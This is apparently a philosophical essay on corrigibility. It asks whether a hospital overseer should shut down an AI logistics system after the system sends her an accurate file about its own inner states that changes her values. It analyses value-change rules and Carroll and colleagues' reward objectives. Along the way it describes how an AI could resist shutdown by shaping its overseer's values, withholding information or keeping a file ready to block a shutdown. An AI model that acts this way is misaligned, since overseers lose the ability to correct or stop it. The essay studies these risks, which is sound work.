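The hospital's file was accurate, so the overseer's approval doesn't come from misleading evidence. A colleague could check for attachment by asking whether she would give the same −5 to shutting down an unfamiliar system with the same inner states. If she would, she cares about that kind of state. If she wants to spare only this system, she has probably grown attached to it, and her gladness is weak evidence that keeping it on was right.

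She might also have been glad either way. If nobody had sent the file, she would have shut the system down, valued the shutdown at 0, and seen nothing to regret. If she would approve of her choice whether or not the machine's states matter, her approval isn't evidence that they do. The strength of her approval isn't evidence either. Being told was worth 3 units by her later values, while not being told would have been worth only 2 by her earlier values, but Harman rejects the idea that we should pick the option we would be more glad of. Harman's example is a woman who can barely support four children. The woman would love a fifth child more than she would enjoy having been prudent, but she still shouldn't have another.

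Governments use a similar test for *nudges*, which steer people by how they present a choice, without removing any options. One test of a good nudge is whether it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test has no unique answer in life-changing choices, because people may be happy whichever way they choose. They suggest that measures of welfare might settle such cases, though it may be impossible to compare the two lives on one scale. The informed-verdict test has the same weakness when it relies on the overseer's approval after her values have changed.

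An obvious repair is to ask the person both before and after they receive the information. The file and the nurse's account both fail this stricter test, because the earlier overseer would object to each. The earlier overseer could therefore block any change of values that reverses a decision, including a change for the better.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) shows that a person can prefer a choice both before and after making it, and the choice can still be bad. Someone without children assigns a value of 120 to remaining childless and 128 to becoming a parent. If he adopts a child, he will come to assign 12 to parenthood and 8 to a childless life. He prefers parenthood at both times, but adopting takes him from a life he rates at about 120 to one he rates at 12. Pettigrew responds by combining a person's values at different times. The example is less troubling for a correction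 decision, because if the overseer's earlier and later values both favor shutdown, they agree on what to do with the system, even if she now feels worse about everything.

### Reaching for a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard's account of *aspiration* offers a middle position. A student may take a music class because she suspects that classical music has a value she can't yet hear. Her present tastes don't fully justify the effort, but she has a dim idea of the value and is trying to learn to appreciate it. If she comes to love the music, she has succeeded at something she was trying to do. On this view, a change of values counts as learning if the person was already trying to acquire the new value.

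The overseer asked whether there was anything else she would want to know. That was a request for facts, and it gives little sign that she wanted to care about machines. Suppose instead that she had spent a year reading about machine welfare, suspecting that her indifference was a failure of imagination, and had asked for the file for that reason. The later verdict would then have a much better claim to govern, because the −5 would complete a project she had begun herself, and her notes from that year would be evidence of it.

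Still, people can aspire to bad values, as when a new manager tries to become someone who doesn't mind ruining her rivals. Someone else can also instill the aspiration. An AI system could send its overseer a year of carefully chosen reading that makes her want to care about the system, and then send the file that changes her values.

Requiring aspiration would also exclude sudden insight. In *On Radical Moral Change*, Liberti sorts changes by whether a person pursues or undergoes them, whether they are gradual or abrupt, and whether they affect core or peripheral values. Callard's music student changes actively and gradually. The nurse's account affects the overseer abruptly and without her seeking it. Liberti thinks such changes can be progressive when they affect core values, because they can disrupt the moral outlook a person grew up with. Liberti quotes a person who read Tolstoy's essays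 on non-violence at 13 and began to question many political convictions. That person may not have been aspiring to anything, and it would be strange to dismiss the change for that reason.

Calling a sudden moral change an epiphany, as some philosophers do, doesn't help a hospital decide whether to trust the change. Liberti reports that the philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson's definition of an epiphanic conversion requires moral improvement, so anyone applying the label must first decide that the new values are better.

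Another middle position relies on the person's own standards for changing her mind. Most people have such standards for values as well as for facts. Someone may be happy to let a long argument with a friend change her politics, but not a drug or a month among flatterers. Christiano said something similar, that an AI should influence a user's values in the way the user wants.

The overseer could write down her standards for accepting a change in her values before she reads any of the material. She might accept a change if she can still explain it a week later, if she still holds it after talking with someone who disagrees, and if the material that prompted it didn't come from the system she is judging. The file fails the last condition because it came from the system she was about to switch off. The same file could pass if it came from an engineer with no stake in the outcome.

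Treating identical pages differently can be reasonable, just as judges withdraw from cases that involve their relatives even when they feel sure they could be fair. The system wrote nothing false, but it gave her a vivid account of its own distress and not of the patients'. She can't tell by introspection how an equally vivid account of a death on the ward would have affected her, but she can find out by asking the nurse to talk to her before she decides.

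Both the earlier and the later overseer can accept such standards without agreeing on the value of shutdown. But reading a persuasive file might change the overseer's standards along with her values, so a list of them is only useful if she wrote it beforehand, and many overseers will never have thought about the matter. A list can also be too strict. If she writes that nothing about a machine's inner states could ever change her mind, the rule protects her from manipulation but also prevents her from learning.

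### Deciding under a mandate

The Russian was giving away his own land, and the Jehovah's Witness was risking his own life. The hospital gave the overseer her power to use for its patients, so it isn't hers in the way the land and the life were theirs. The instructions and purposes that come with this power are her *mandate*.

Dworkin's argument for autonomy protects even foolish choices, because they help to make a person's life her own. Nobody has a similar right to make foolish choices about a hospital's blood supply. So a competent person's right to change her mind about her own affairs doesn't show that the overseer may change her mind about her mandate. In Parfit's example, a general who changes his mind about the dawn attack can cancel the order but a soldier can't, and the overseer is more like the soldier.

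People who make medical decisions for others are a closer comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orthodox order of priority for deciding for patients who were once competent, in which the decision-maker never simply applies her own values. She follows the patient's directive if there is one. Otherwise she reconstructs what the patient would have decided, and if she knows too little for that, she chooses what would be best for the patient.

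An overseer could decide in much the same way. She would follow the hospital's written policy on shutdown. If the policy didn't cover the case, she would do what the people who appointed her would want, or, if she couldn't tell, what was best for the people she serves. If the hospital shares her original utilities, she should shut the system down, whatever she now feels about it.

This supports the earlier verdict only because the overseer's earlier values matched the hospital's. In the nurse's case, the hospital's board might always have valued running a defective system at −50, while the overseer had been using −30. If so, her mandate required shutdown all along, and the later verdict should govern because the nurse's account corrected her departure from that mandate.

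In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul discuss effective altruists, who use evidence and reason to try to do the most good they can. Some consider working in finance so they can donate most of their pay. Someone who does this may lose her commitment, or decide she needs more money for herself than she used to think. Sebo and Paul ask whether she would then be responding rationally to new information or rationalizing what her new social world had taught her to want.

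Sebo and Paul contrast two ways of planning for a change in one's values. On the *ex ante privilege view*, a person acts only on her present preferences and uses forecasts of her future ones to inform them. On the *equal weight view*, her present and expected future preferences count equally. People deciding about their own lives may favor their present preferences because they don't want to lose themselves or act on values that feel alien. Sebo and Paul set these reasons aside because effective altruists care more about doing good. If an altruist's future self will be at least as informed and rational as her present self, favoring her present values looks arbitrary.

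The same reasoning removes one of the overseer's reasons for keeping her earlier values, which is that the new ones aren't really hers. But it doesn't support a general preference for the later ones. Sebo and Paul point out that this kind of impartiality may also require giving weight to other people's preferences. The overseer's later view would then count alongside those of patients, nurses and her earlier self, with no extra authority for being the latest.

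The banker's case also gives institutions a reason to set mandates. A charity counting on her donations can't easily tell a sincere reassessment from a rationalization, and she may not be able to either. Similarly, a hospital can't easily tell whether its overseer has seen something the hospital missed or has grown fond of the scheduling software. If the hospital writes down what the overseer should protect, it doesn't have to settle that question each time her priorities change.

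The hospital can also change its mandate. The overseer can tell the board that she now thinks shutting the system down does harm, that the policy ignores this harm, and that she wants the board to decide whether it should count. Only the board has the authority to change the policy. Referral also separates the person moved by the file from the people who decide what to do about it.

But if the board reads the whole file, its members' values may change as hers did. Sebo and Paul think that groups can have transformative experiences too, and that a company may change its priorities after it hires someone or adopts a new policy. If the board reads only a summary, it may miss what persuaded her. A sensible board could have some members read the file first, some hear the nurse first, and some read only the engineers' findings. Unlike an overseer who reads alone, the members could then compare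 their verdicts, and if they disagreed, they would at least know that the order or vividness of the material might be the reason.

Referral also takes time. Suppose the −2 for leaving the system on reflects a risk spread evenly over a year, and the board can meet within a week. By the overseer's earlier values, leaving the system on for that week loses 2/52, or about 0.04. By her later values, shutting it down at once loses 3 units compared with leaving it on. In this case she should wait. But if the system could do serious damage within days, or could use the week to make itself harder to stop, she should shut it down first and ask the board afterwards.

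The argument from the mandate is weaker if the hospital appointed the overseer to use her own judgment. Hospitals usually look for a thoughtful person and ask her to act responsibly, rather than giving her a table of utilities. Political theorists distinguish a *delegate*, who carries out the wishes of the people she represents, from a *trustee*, who uses her own judgment on their behalf. A trustee who reports every new moral thought to the board isn't doing her job. If an inspector of animal laboratories who has never worried about fish reads a good review of the research on fish pain and begins to object to procedures she used to approve, many people would say she has become a better inspector.

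Even a trustee has a duty to get the weights right, not to follow whatever values she holds that day. Her present values are only her current opinion of what the weights should be, and she owes the people she serves reasons for that opinion that they can assess. For example, she could say that engineers have found states in the system that work like distress, and that the hospital already gives weight to distress in animals. If she can say only that she can't bear to switch the system off now that she has read the file, the hospital learns how she feels but very little about how much weight shutdown deserves.

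After the board has heard the overseer and kept its policy, she may still believe that shutting the system down would be seriously wrong. Her own convictions then matter in a way they didn't before, because the question is now whether she personally should do it. She can step aside and let a colleague decide. Dworkin's argument about living by one's own convictions supports her in refusing to shut the system down, but it gives her no right to keep it running. If several overseers in a row read the file and stepped aside, the board would have to investigate whether its policy was wrong or the system had found a way to get rid of its overseers, since either could explain the pattern.

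## Can a formal rule combine the earlier and the later verdict?

If nobody can show that the overseer's earlier or later values should be used alone, a formula might still combine the two sets of utilities into one decision. Leaving the hospital's system running has a utility of −2 under both sets, while shutting it down has a utility of 0 under the earlier set and −5 under the later one. A philosopher has worked out such a formula for people choosing how to live, and AI researchers have compared eight formulas for systems that change the people they serve.

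### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew (2018), in a draft of the 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares a person to an institution. The University of Bristol existed in both 1925 and 2018, though with different members. A person likewise consists of past, present and future selves, each with its own utilities. The present self makes decisions on behalf of all of them, as a chief executive does for an institution.

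The present self gives each self a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The value of an outcome is the weighted average of the utilities that the selves assign to it. The present self then calculates each option's expected value using only her present credences and chooses the option with the highest.

Beliefs and utilities are treated differently because people who want different things can still all want an accurate estimate of the facts. If the chair of a committee treats the other members' opinions as evidence and then acts on her own best estimate, they have no grounds for complaint, but if she acts on her own utilities, they can complain that she ignored what they wanted.

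Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that any other compromise is needlessly far from every self's utilities. For example, an overseer might value shutdown at 0 and running at −2 before reading the file, and shutdown at −5 and running at −2 afterward. Valuing both options at −2 is a weighted average of these utilities, and it is closer to both selves' utilities than a compromise that values shutdown at −2 and running at 0.

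After reading the file, the overseer gives weight *w* to her earlier self and 1 − *w* to her later self. Shutdown is worth −5 × (1 − *w*) and running is worth −2, so she shuts the system down only if *w* is above 0.6. With equal weights, shutdown is worth −2.5 and she leaves the system on.

In the nurse's case, shutdown is worth 0 to both selves, and running is worth +2 to the earlier self and −2 to the later one. The weighted average for running is 4*w* − 2, so she leaves the system on if *w* is above 0.5. Weights above 0.6 therefore give the earlier verdict in both cases, and weights below 0.5 give the later one. A weight of 0.55 keeps the system running in both cases, which matches the later verdict about the file and the earlier verdict about the nurse's account.

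The rule works differently when the options lead to different selves. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and will then value the police job at 10 and the conservation job at 1. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of *a* and her future self a weight of 1 − *a*. The police job is then worth 3*a* + 10(1 − *a*), and the conservation job is worth 5, so she should join the police if *a* is below 5/7 (about 0.71).

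The rule counts only what each self thinks of the life she actually gets. It leaves out the 1 that Aneri would give to conservation as a police officer, because she isn't a police officer if she chooses conservation.

An overseer who could foresee the file's effect on her would therefore keep it closed, whatever the weights. If she doesn't open it, she shuts the system down, which every self in that world values at 0. If she opens it, she leaves the system on, which every self in that world values at −2. By her later values, reading the file was worth 3 units, but she never acquires those values if she leaves it closed. So the rule might give her later self a large say after she reads the file, but it gives that self no say over whether she reads it.

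### What could set the weights?

Pettigrew finds few rational limits on the weights beyond requiring that they add up to 1. He offers considerations that a person might reasonably use to set them, most based on Parfit's idea that what matters between two selves is how closely they are connected. For example, one self may have made sacrifices that benefit another, or the two may share memories and beliefs or care about the same things.

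Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. On that view, the overseer should follow her later verdict as soon as she finishes reading, and her earlier self's wishes have no weight. Pettigrew disagrees, using the example of Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she stopped caring about music and started caring about particle physics. Her years of study won her a university place in physics, so she benefits from sacrifices that her past selves made for a different purpose. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give those past selves' wishes some weight. Similarly, if the overseer got her job through years of work on patient safety, her earlier self would have some claim on how she uses it.

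Connectedness alone probably can't give the earlier self a weight above 0.6 once the overseer has read the file. Nobody is more closely connected to a past self than to her present one, so if there are only two selves, the earlier one gets at most half the weight. If the overseer had applied the rule the day before, expecting to read the file, she would have given at least half the weight to the values she held then. The date she applies the rule may therefore determine the outcome, which the average was meant to prevent.

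The result also depends on how many past selves the rule counts. Suppose each past self gets half as much weight as the present self. If the overseer's whole earlier life counts as one self, that self gets 1/3 of the total weight, and the system stays on. If each of her last five years counts as a separate self, those selves together get 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71, and she shuts the system down. She could adjust the weights to cancel this effect, but she would need a reason to do so.

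Someone may also act against her values without changing them. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Bill, a lifelong atheist, is so frightened on his deathbed that he wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values haven't changed and that terror, like temptation, is interfering with his ability to act on them. Brenda becomes a believer after visiting Michelangelo's *Pietà* every day of a trip to the Vatican. When she is dying after a car accident on the way home, her wish for a priest expresses her new values. An overseer who spares the system while still shaken by the file may resemble Bill. In that case there is no later self to include in the average, and the earlier verdict stands.

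Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the rule gives little practical guidance because it puts so few limits on the weights. She discusses Fernando, who can now commit a tenth of his future pension to charity but will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets when he retires. Pettigrew favors the commitment because Fernando is closest to his present self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. The same reasoning would have her commit the money to portraits, though it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to her better, later values. The rule also allows that weighting. But an overseer who weighted her values this way would already have to know whether 0 or −5 is the better value for shutdown, so she wouldn't need the average.

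The rule's answer can also depend on how much detail someone uses to describe the outcomes. In an example from Pettigrew, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, and his utilities change as he learns whether she is an introvert or an extrovert. If the outcomes include only whether he adopts her, adoption is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. If they also include her temperament, the same utilities with equal weights make adoption worth 0. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. In the hospital case, the description would have to include the system's inner states from the start, although the overseer saw no reason to include them until she had read the file.

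### Two selves on one scale

A weighted average of the two verdicts makes sense only if the utilities of the overseer's earlier and later selves are on the same scale. The philosopher R. A. Briggs raised this problem for changing selves in 2015. Without a common scale, taking the average would be like calculating the Earth's average temperature by combining Celsius readings from the north with Fahrenheit readings from the south.

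Decision theorists usually measure utility by the risks a person will take. They assign any two numbers, such as 0 and 1, to her worst and best outcomes. Another outcome has a utility of 0.75 if she is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 0.75 chance of the best outcome and a 0.25 chance of the worst. For the earlier overseer, shutdown has a utility of 0.75 if a defective system running is 0 and a sound one running is 1. Utilities of −30 for the defective system, 0 for shutdown and +10 for the sound one describe the same attitudes, because only the ratios of the differences between utilities matter.

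Rescaling one self's utilities doesn't change her own decisions, but it does change the weighted average. If all the later overseer's utilities are doubled, shutdown is worth −10 to her and running −4, and the earlier self needs a weight above 0.75 for shutdown to win. If they are halved, the earlier self needs a weight above only about 0.43. The threshold of 0.6 therefore depends on the assumption that a unit of utility meant the same to the overseer before and after the file.

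Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to compare utility scales, but Pettigrew rejects most of them for comparing a person's earlier and later selves. John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's place and ranking the results, but a person may be unable to imagine being a self she has not yet become. The *zero-one rule* sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew objects that a man who keeps imagining worse tortures would raise the utility he gets from a lemon ice cream, because other outcomes move up the scale when the worst outcome gets worse.

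The nurse's account has the same effect on the overseer. It makes her worst outcome worse, so shutdown rises from 0.75 to 0.83 on the zero-one scale, although she values shutdown itself no differently. Running is worth 0.8 on that scale to both her earlier and later selves. If the two selves get equal weight, shutdown and running tie on the original utilities, but the zero-one rule gives about 0.79 for shutdown and 0.8 for running, so the system stays on.

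Another proposal, which Jacob Ross made for uncertainty between moral theories, is to find two outcomes whose values are the same for both selves and use them to put the two sets of values on one scale. The hospital example has two such outcomes, but only by assumption. Running a sound system is worth +10 and running a defective one −30, both before and after the file. A real overseer who has come to mind halting the system might also be a little glad each time she sees it running, which would change both numbers.

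Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences. Aneri might judge that life as a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream is now better for her than it used to be, and that the increase exactly equals the amount by which she used to value chocolate over vanilla in that life. Two such judgments are enough to fix the unit and the zero of the later scale. They are easier to make than judgments about absolute intensity, but she still has to make them from memory, after her values have changed.

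Once the overseer has read the file, she needs only a common unit for her earlier and later utilities, not a common zero. The same two selves will judge shutdown and running, so adding 3 to all her later utilities would raise both options equally. When she is deciding whether to open the file, she also needs a common zero, because her later self exists only if she opens it. Adding 3 to her later utilities makes leaving the system on worth +1 to her later self, and opening the file beats keeping it closed if her earlier self's weight is below 1/3. The earlier result, that she should keep the file closed whatever the weights, holds only if the two scales share a zero.

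### AI systems that change their users

An AI system's designers face a similar problem when the system changes what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard model of a system that acts step by step, a *Markov decision process*. This model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a *reward function* that scores each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and the reward function stays the same throughout.

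A *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP, adds a person who can change. The Greek letter θ stands for the person's *cognitive state*, which includes anything in their mind that affects how they would score a step. The model has five parts:

- *S*, the states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states
- *A*, the AI system's actions
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ and the person to cognitive state θ′ when the AI takes action *a*
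- *R*_θ, a separate reward function for each cognitive state

An action can therefore change both the world and the person, and two cognitive states can give the same step different scores.

For each cognitive state θ, some policy has the highest expected total reward by that state's reward function. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the reward functions of all reachable cognitive states, meaning those that some policy could bring about. The hospital case is ambiguous because the overseer's credence of 0.3 lies between her two thresholds for shutdown, 0.25 and 0.375.

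The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he has his original outlook.

| Bob's cognitive state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The best policy by Bob's original values is never to show him the theories, even if he already believes them, while the best policy by his new values is always to show them, even if he has stopped believing them. No policy is best by both sets of values, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

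Most people will side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues give a second story with the same structure and numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She hates nudges while tired but wants them once energized. In this case, however, many people would side with the changed Diana, though some would find the nudges paternalistic. A rule that uses only the structure and numbers must treat both cases alike, so it goes against common intuitions in at least one.

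Making the person's cognitive state part of the state of the world, with a single reward function for everything, doesn't remove the ambiguity. That function still has to score the step on which Bob changes, so its designer has to decide whether it uses Bob's earlier or later view. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has made that choice, a DR-MDP can always be converted into an ordinary Markov decision process. The conversion lets engineers use standard methods to find the best policy, but it doesn't help them choose which view to use.

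The model also combines beliefs and values in one cognitive state, θ. In the hospital case, a forged inspection report and the file on the system's inner states would both change θ. Carroll and colleagues grant that it seems strange to call a change of belief a change of reward function, but they doubt that current methods for learning what people want can separate the two. So if an overseer learned of a forgery and returned to her earlier belief, any rule built on the model would treat her as having changed her values.

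### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score a policy when the person may change. Three of them follow the person wherever she goes.

The *real-time reward* objective scores each step by the person's values at that step. Recommender systems trained to increase clicks over time work in roughly this way. Over three steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and doing nothing scores 30. Over two steps, showing them scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. A system that plans far enough ahead will therefore upset Bob at first because he later becomes easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for a class of simple cases with two cognitive states, that if the changed person's long-run average score is higher than the unchanged person's, changing them scores higher over a long enough planning horizon.

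Under the real-time objective, the original Bob could not settle the matter by giving a much lower score than −100 to becoming a conspiracy theorist, even if he thinks it is that bad. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on adjusting them forever. A weighted average has the same problem. An overseer who knew that the hospital would average her earlier and later utilities could write down −1,000 instead of −30 beforehand to make sure her earlier verdict prevailed.

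The *final reward* objective scores every step by the values the person ends up with. This is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. But the objective gives no weight to Bob's original values, so showing him conspiracy theories scores highest even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues find it similar to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can raise its rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

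The *myopic reward* objective counts only the reward from the next step, so the system gains nothing by changing people to get more reward later. This removes slow manipulation, but not manipulation that raises reward immediately. In one example, a myopic system serves clickbait because it increases engagement now, even though it leaves users disillusioned later, while a system that plans further ahead stops serving it. Myopic systems are also worse at anything that requires planning.

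Two objectives score every step by a single set of values. One of them, the *initial reward* objective, uses the values the person had at the start. It protects the original Bob, but if training begins after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one and to draw him back into conspiracy theories if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. The objective can also lead the AI to change people for the worse. Derek, an example they adapt from Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. His initial values favor pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though he would then score every step at −10.

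The *privileged reward* objective uses whichever values the designer believes are correct, such as those of an idealized, fully informed person. Nothing is wrong with it if the designer chooses well, but it doesn't help the designer choose, and it can leave people as unhappy as Derek.

The last three objectives depend on an *inaction baseline*, which is what would happen, or what the person would come to value, if the AI did nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it makes some course of their values more or less likely than it would be under inaction. This definition ignores intentions, so a system that changes someone's values by accident still counts as influencing them.

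The *natural shifts* objective scores each step by the values the person would probably have had at that point without the AI. It allows for ordinary growth and so avoids lock-in. But the AI gets no credit for helping someone improve beyond what they would have managed alone, and it still pushes Derek into poetry, since without the AI he would have kept longing for it.

The *constrained real-time* objective uses the person's values at each step, but permits only policies that leave those values on their natural course. This prevents influence, but in most of the examples the only acceptable policy is to do nothing.

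*ParetoUD* (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction. Among the accepted policies, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Under the other seven objectives, the best policy can be worse than inaction by some version's values. ParetoUD prevents this, but it selects inaction for both Bob and Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept such caution or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

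### The rules applied to the file

Carroll and colleagues designed these objectives for an AI that acts on a person's behalf, not for a person who decides what to do with the AI. Applying them to the hospital's system therefore means asking both whether the overseer should receive the file and what should happen to the system once she has read it. The table assumes that only the outcome of her decision gets a score, that she follows the values she holds at the time unless the rule overrides them, and that she would not have learned the file's contents any other way.

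| Rule | Before she reads the file | Once she has read it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Keep it closed, shut down | Shut down only if the earlier self's weight is above 0.6 |
| Initial reward | Keep it closed, shut down | Shut down |
| Real-time and final reward | Keep it closed, shut down | Leave running |
| Myopic reward | No preference about the file | Leave running |
| Natural shifts | Keep it closed, shut down | Shut down |
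| Constrained real-time | Keep it closed, shut down | The file has already broken the constraint |
| Privileged reward, earlier values | Keep it closed, shut down | Shut down |
| Privileged reward, later values | Open it, leave running | Leave running |
| ParetoUD, if inaction leaves the system on | Leave running | Leave running |
| ParetoUD, if inaction stops the system | Shut down | Shut down |

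The final reward objective favors keeping the overseer uninformed, because informed people can be harder to satisfy. An overseer who never reads the file shuts the system down and values that at 0. One who has read it can do no better than −2, because they now find something wrong with every option.

That preference would reverse for a more cheerful file. Suppose the system could send the overseer an accurate record of the patients it had helped to save, which would raise her utility for a sound system from +10 to +30. Running would then be worth 0.7 × 30 − 9 = 12 by her final values, so the objective favors sending the record and leaving the system on. By her earlier values, running is still worth −2. Both files are accurate, but they differ in how pleased she would be with the system after reading them.

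In the nurse's case, the overseer would hear the account without any help from the AI, and it would move her from leaving the system on, valued at +2, to shutting it down, valued at 0. A system trained on her initial, real-time or final values would gain 2 units by keeping the nurse out of her office. Under the natural shifts objective, it would have no such incentive, because without the AI she would have heard the nurse and come to value a defective system at −50. By those values, keeping the nurse away is worth −2 and letting the nurse talk is worth 0.

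The natural shifts objective is also a weighted average, with the weights set by a forecast. Let *q* be the probability that engineers would have published the same findings about the system's inner states anyway and that the overseer would have read them. Shutdown is then worth −5*q*, so it beats running if *q* is below 0.4, which is the same as giving her earlier values a weight above 0.6. The forecast gives a reason for the weights, which connectedness struggles to do. But it makes the decision depend on the engineers' publishing plans, which have little to do with how much the system's distress matters.

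### What counts as doing nothing?

Carroll and colleagues describe their unanimity rule as a guarantee that people are better off than if the system didn't exist. For an AI that recommends videos, not existing is much the same as doing nothing. But the hospital's system is already running, so its "inaction" could mean at least three things.

If inaction means that nobody touches the system, the system stays on, which is worth −2 by both the overseer's earlier and later values. Shutdown is worth 0 by her earlier values and −5 by her later ones, so it fails the test and the system keeps running. If the system stops each month unless someone renews it, inaction means shutdown. Leaving the system on then fails the test, because it is 2 units worse than shutdown by her earlier values. If inaction means only that the AI sends no file, the overseer shuts the system down as she had planned. Sending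 the file then fails the test, because it leads to a loss of 2 units by her earlier values.

So the unanimity rule protects whichever option its user has defined as inaction. If the default is "keep running", a single fact that would make the overseer mind shutdown enough can block a shutdown that she would otherwise order. This is true even if she never learns the fact, because the rule counts the verdict of every reachable version of her, and the version who has read the file is reachable as long as the AI could send it.

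A reachable version may also be one that only manipulation could produce. Suppose some film, true or false, would make her value shutdown at −30. Even if her credence in a defect were 0.9, running would be worth 1 − 27 = −26, which is better than −30, so the version of her who had seen the film would object to shutdown. The unanimity rule would then leave an almost certainly defective system running because of a film that nobody has shown her. Excluding versions that only manipulation could produce would solve this, but someone would then have to decide which influences are manipulative, and the rule was attractive because it avoided that decision.

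The unanimity rule still allows shutdown if every version of her prefers it to leaving the system on. It would allow a gentler way of halting the system, which her later self valued at −1. But the rule gives an AI system whose developers want to keep it running a strong reason to have an emotionally moving file ready to show its overseer.

Even an honest designer would find it hard to set the baseline for a system that has run for years. If the system normally sends the overseer a monthly report on its inner states, stopping the reports could count as inaction or as a decision to withhold information from her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and describe the baseline for their own clickbait example as somewhat arbitrary.

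### Criticism and tests since 2024

Some critics reject the reward function as a model of what people value. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility numbers leave out much of what values mean to people, and that some values can't be compared on one scale. They propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people affected. For a hospital overseer, such standards would be more like a mandate than an average of the earlier and later verdicts. Carroll and colleagues accept that reward functions may be a poor way to represent norms, but argue that a sufficiently complicated one can produce any behavior a designer wants.

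They also acknowledge that their model's reward functions score what happens in the world but not changes in the overseer. Two overseers might have the same utilities for shutdown and for running, while one is happy to let a file change her values and the other would resent it. The model treats them alike, so none of the eight objectives can account for that difference.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems inevitably shape preferences, and propose to govern how preferences develop instead of choosing which ones to satisfy. They distinguish passing wants, practical goals, a person's sense of identity and abstract values, which can conflict with one another. A single score of −5 doesn't show which of these changed when the overseer read the file. If it was a passing want, she can wait for it to fade, an option that a weighted average can't produce.

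They add that asking people for their preferences partly creates those preferences. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people were more favorable to a medical treatment described by its survival rate than to the same treatment described by its death rate. An overseer asked to put a number on a patient's death may likewise give different numbers depending on how the question describes it. Every rule in the table needs such numbers from both her earlier and later selves.

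Kanwal and Tran want a person's values to develop in a way that is coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These conditions are sensible, and they could rule out the forged report and perhaps a system that chose its files for their effect. But when the file is accurate, requiring endorsement on reflection doesn't settle the original disagreement, because the overseer's earlier and later selves would reach different answers on reflection.

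Support for these rules comes from argument and calculation. Pettigrew reasons from imagined cases. Carroll and colleagues calculate the best policies for five small invented problems and leave studies with real human data to future work. The closest method they know of for learning how a person's preferences change comes from earlier recommender-system research that used simulated users.

A test on people would require a large group whose members share the same possible cognitive states, so that researchers could learn from some of them what others would come to value. A hospital has only one overseer, but researchers could still ask many people to assign values to shutting the AI down and leaving it running. Some would have to answer before reading an accurate file and others after, because a person who has read it can no longer answer as someone who hasn't. Researchers could then apply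 each rule to the numbers and ask the participants whether they accept the result.

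## What may a corrigible AI tell an overseer whose values might change?

The hospital's logistics system has to decide whether to send the overseer the file before anyone can weigh her earlier values against her later ones. She has asked whether there is anything else she would want to know. She will leave the system running if it sends the file and shut it down if it sends nothing. Soares and colleagues banned manipulation without defining it. Later researchers have proposed more exact versions of corrigibility, and the file is a hard case for all of them.

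### Removing the motive

A system that earns reward only while it runs has a reason to send any file that will keep it running. Suppose the hospital's system gets 20 if it sends the file and stays on, and 0 if it stays silent and is shut down. *Utility indifference* removes this motive by giving the system a compensating reward whenever someone shuts it down. If that reward is 20, the system gains nothing by changing the overseer's mind.

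The system gains nothing by informing her either. Suppose it could run an infallible check on itself for defects, which would be worth 7 to the overseer at her credence of 0.3. If the computing time lowers the system's payoff by 0.1, it gets 19.9 by informing her and 20 by keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet. In a refinement called *causal indifference*, the system prepares for orders both to shut down and to continue, as though nothing it did could affect which one arrives. This discourages it from building subsystems that nobody can switch off. But Carey and Everitt point out in *Human Control* that it still has no incentive to inform the human properly.

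Indifference also doesn't stop the file from changing the overseer's values. If the hospital gives the system a reward of 0.5 for answering questions thoroughly, the system will send the file to earn that reward, and the change will be just as large as if the system had sent it to save itself.

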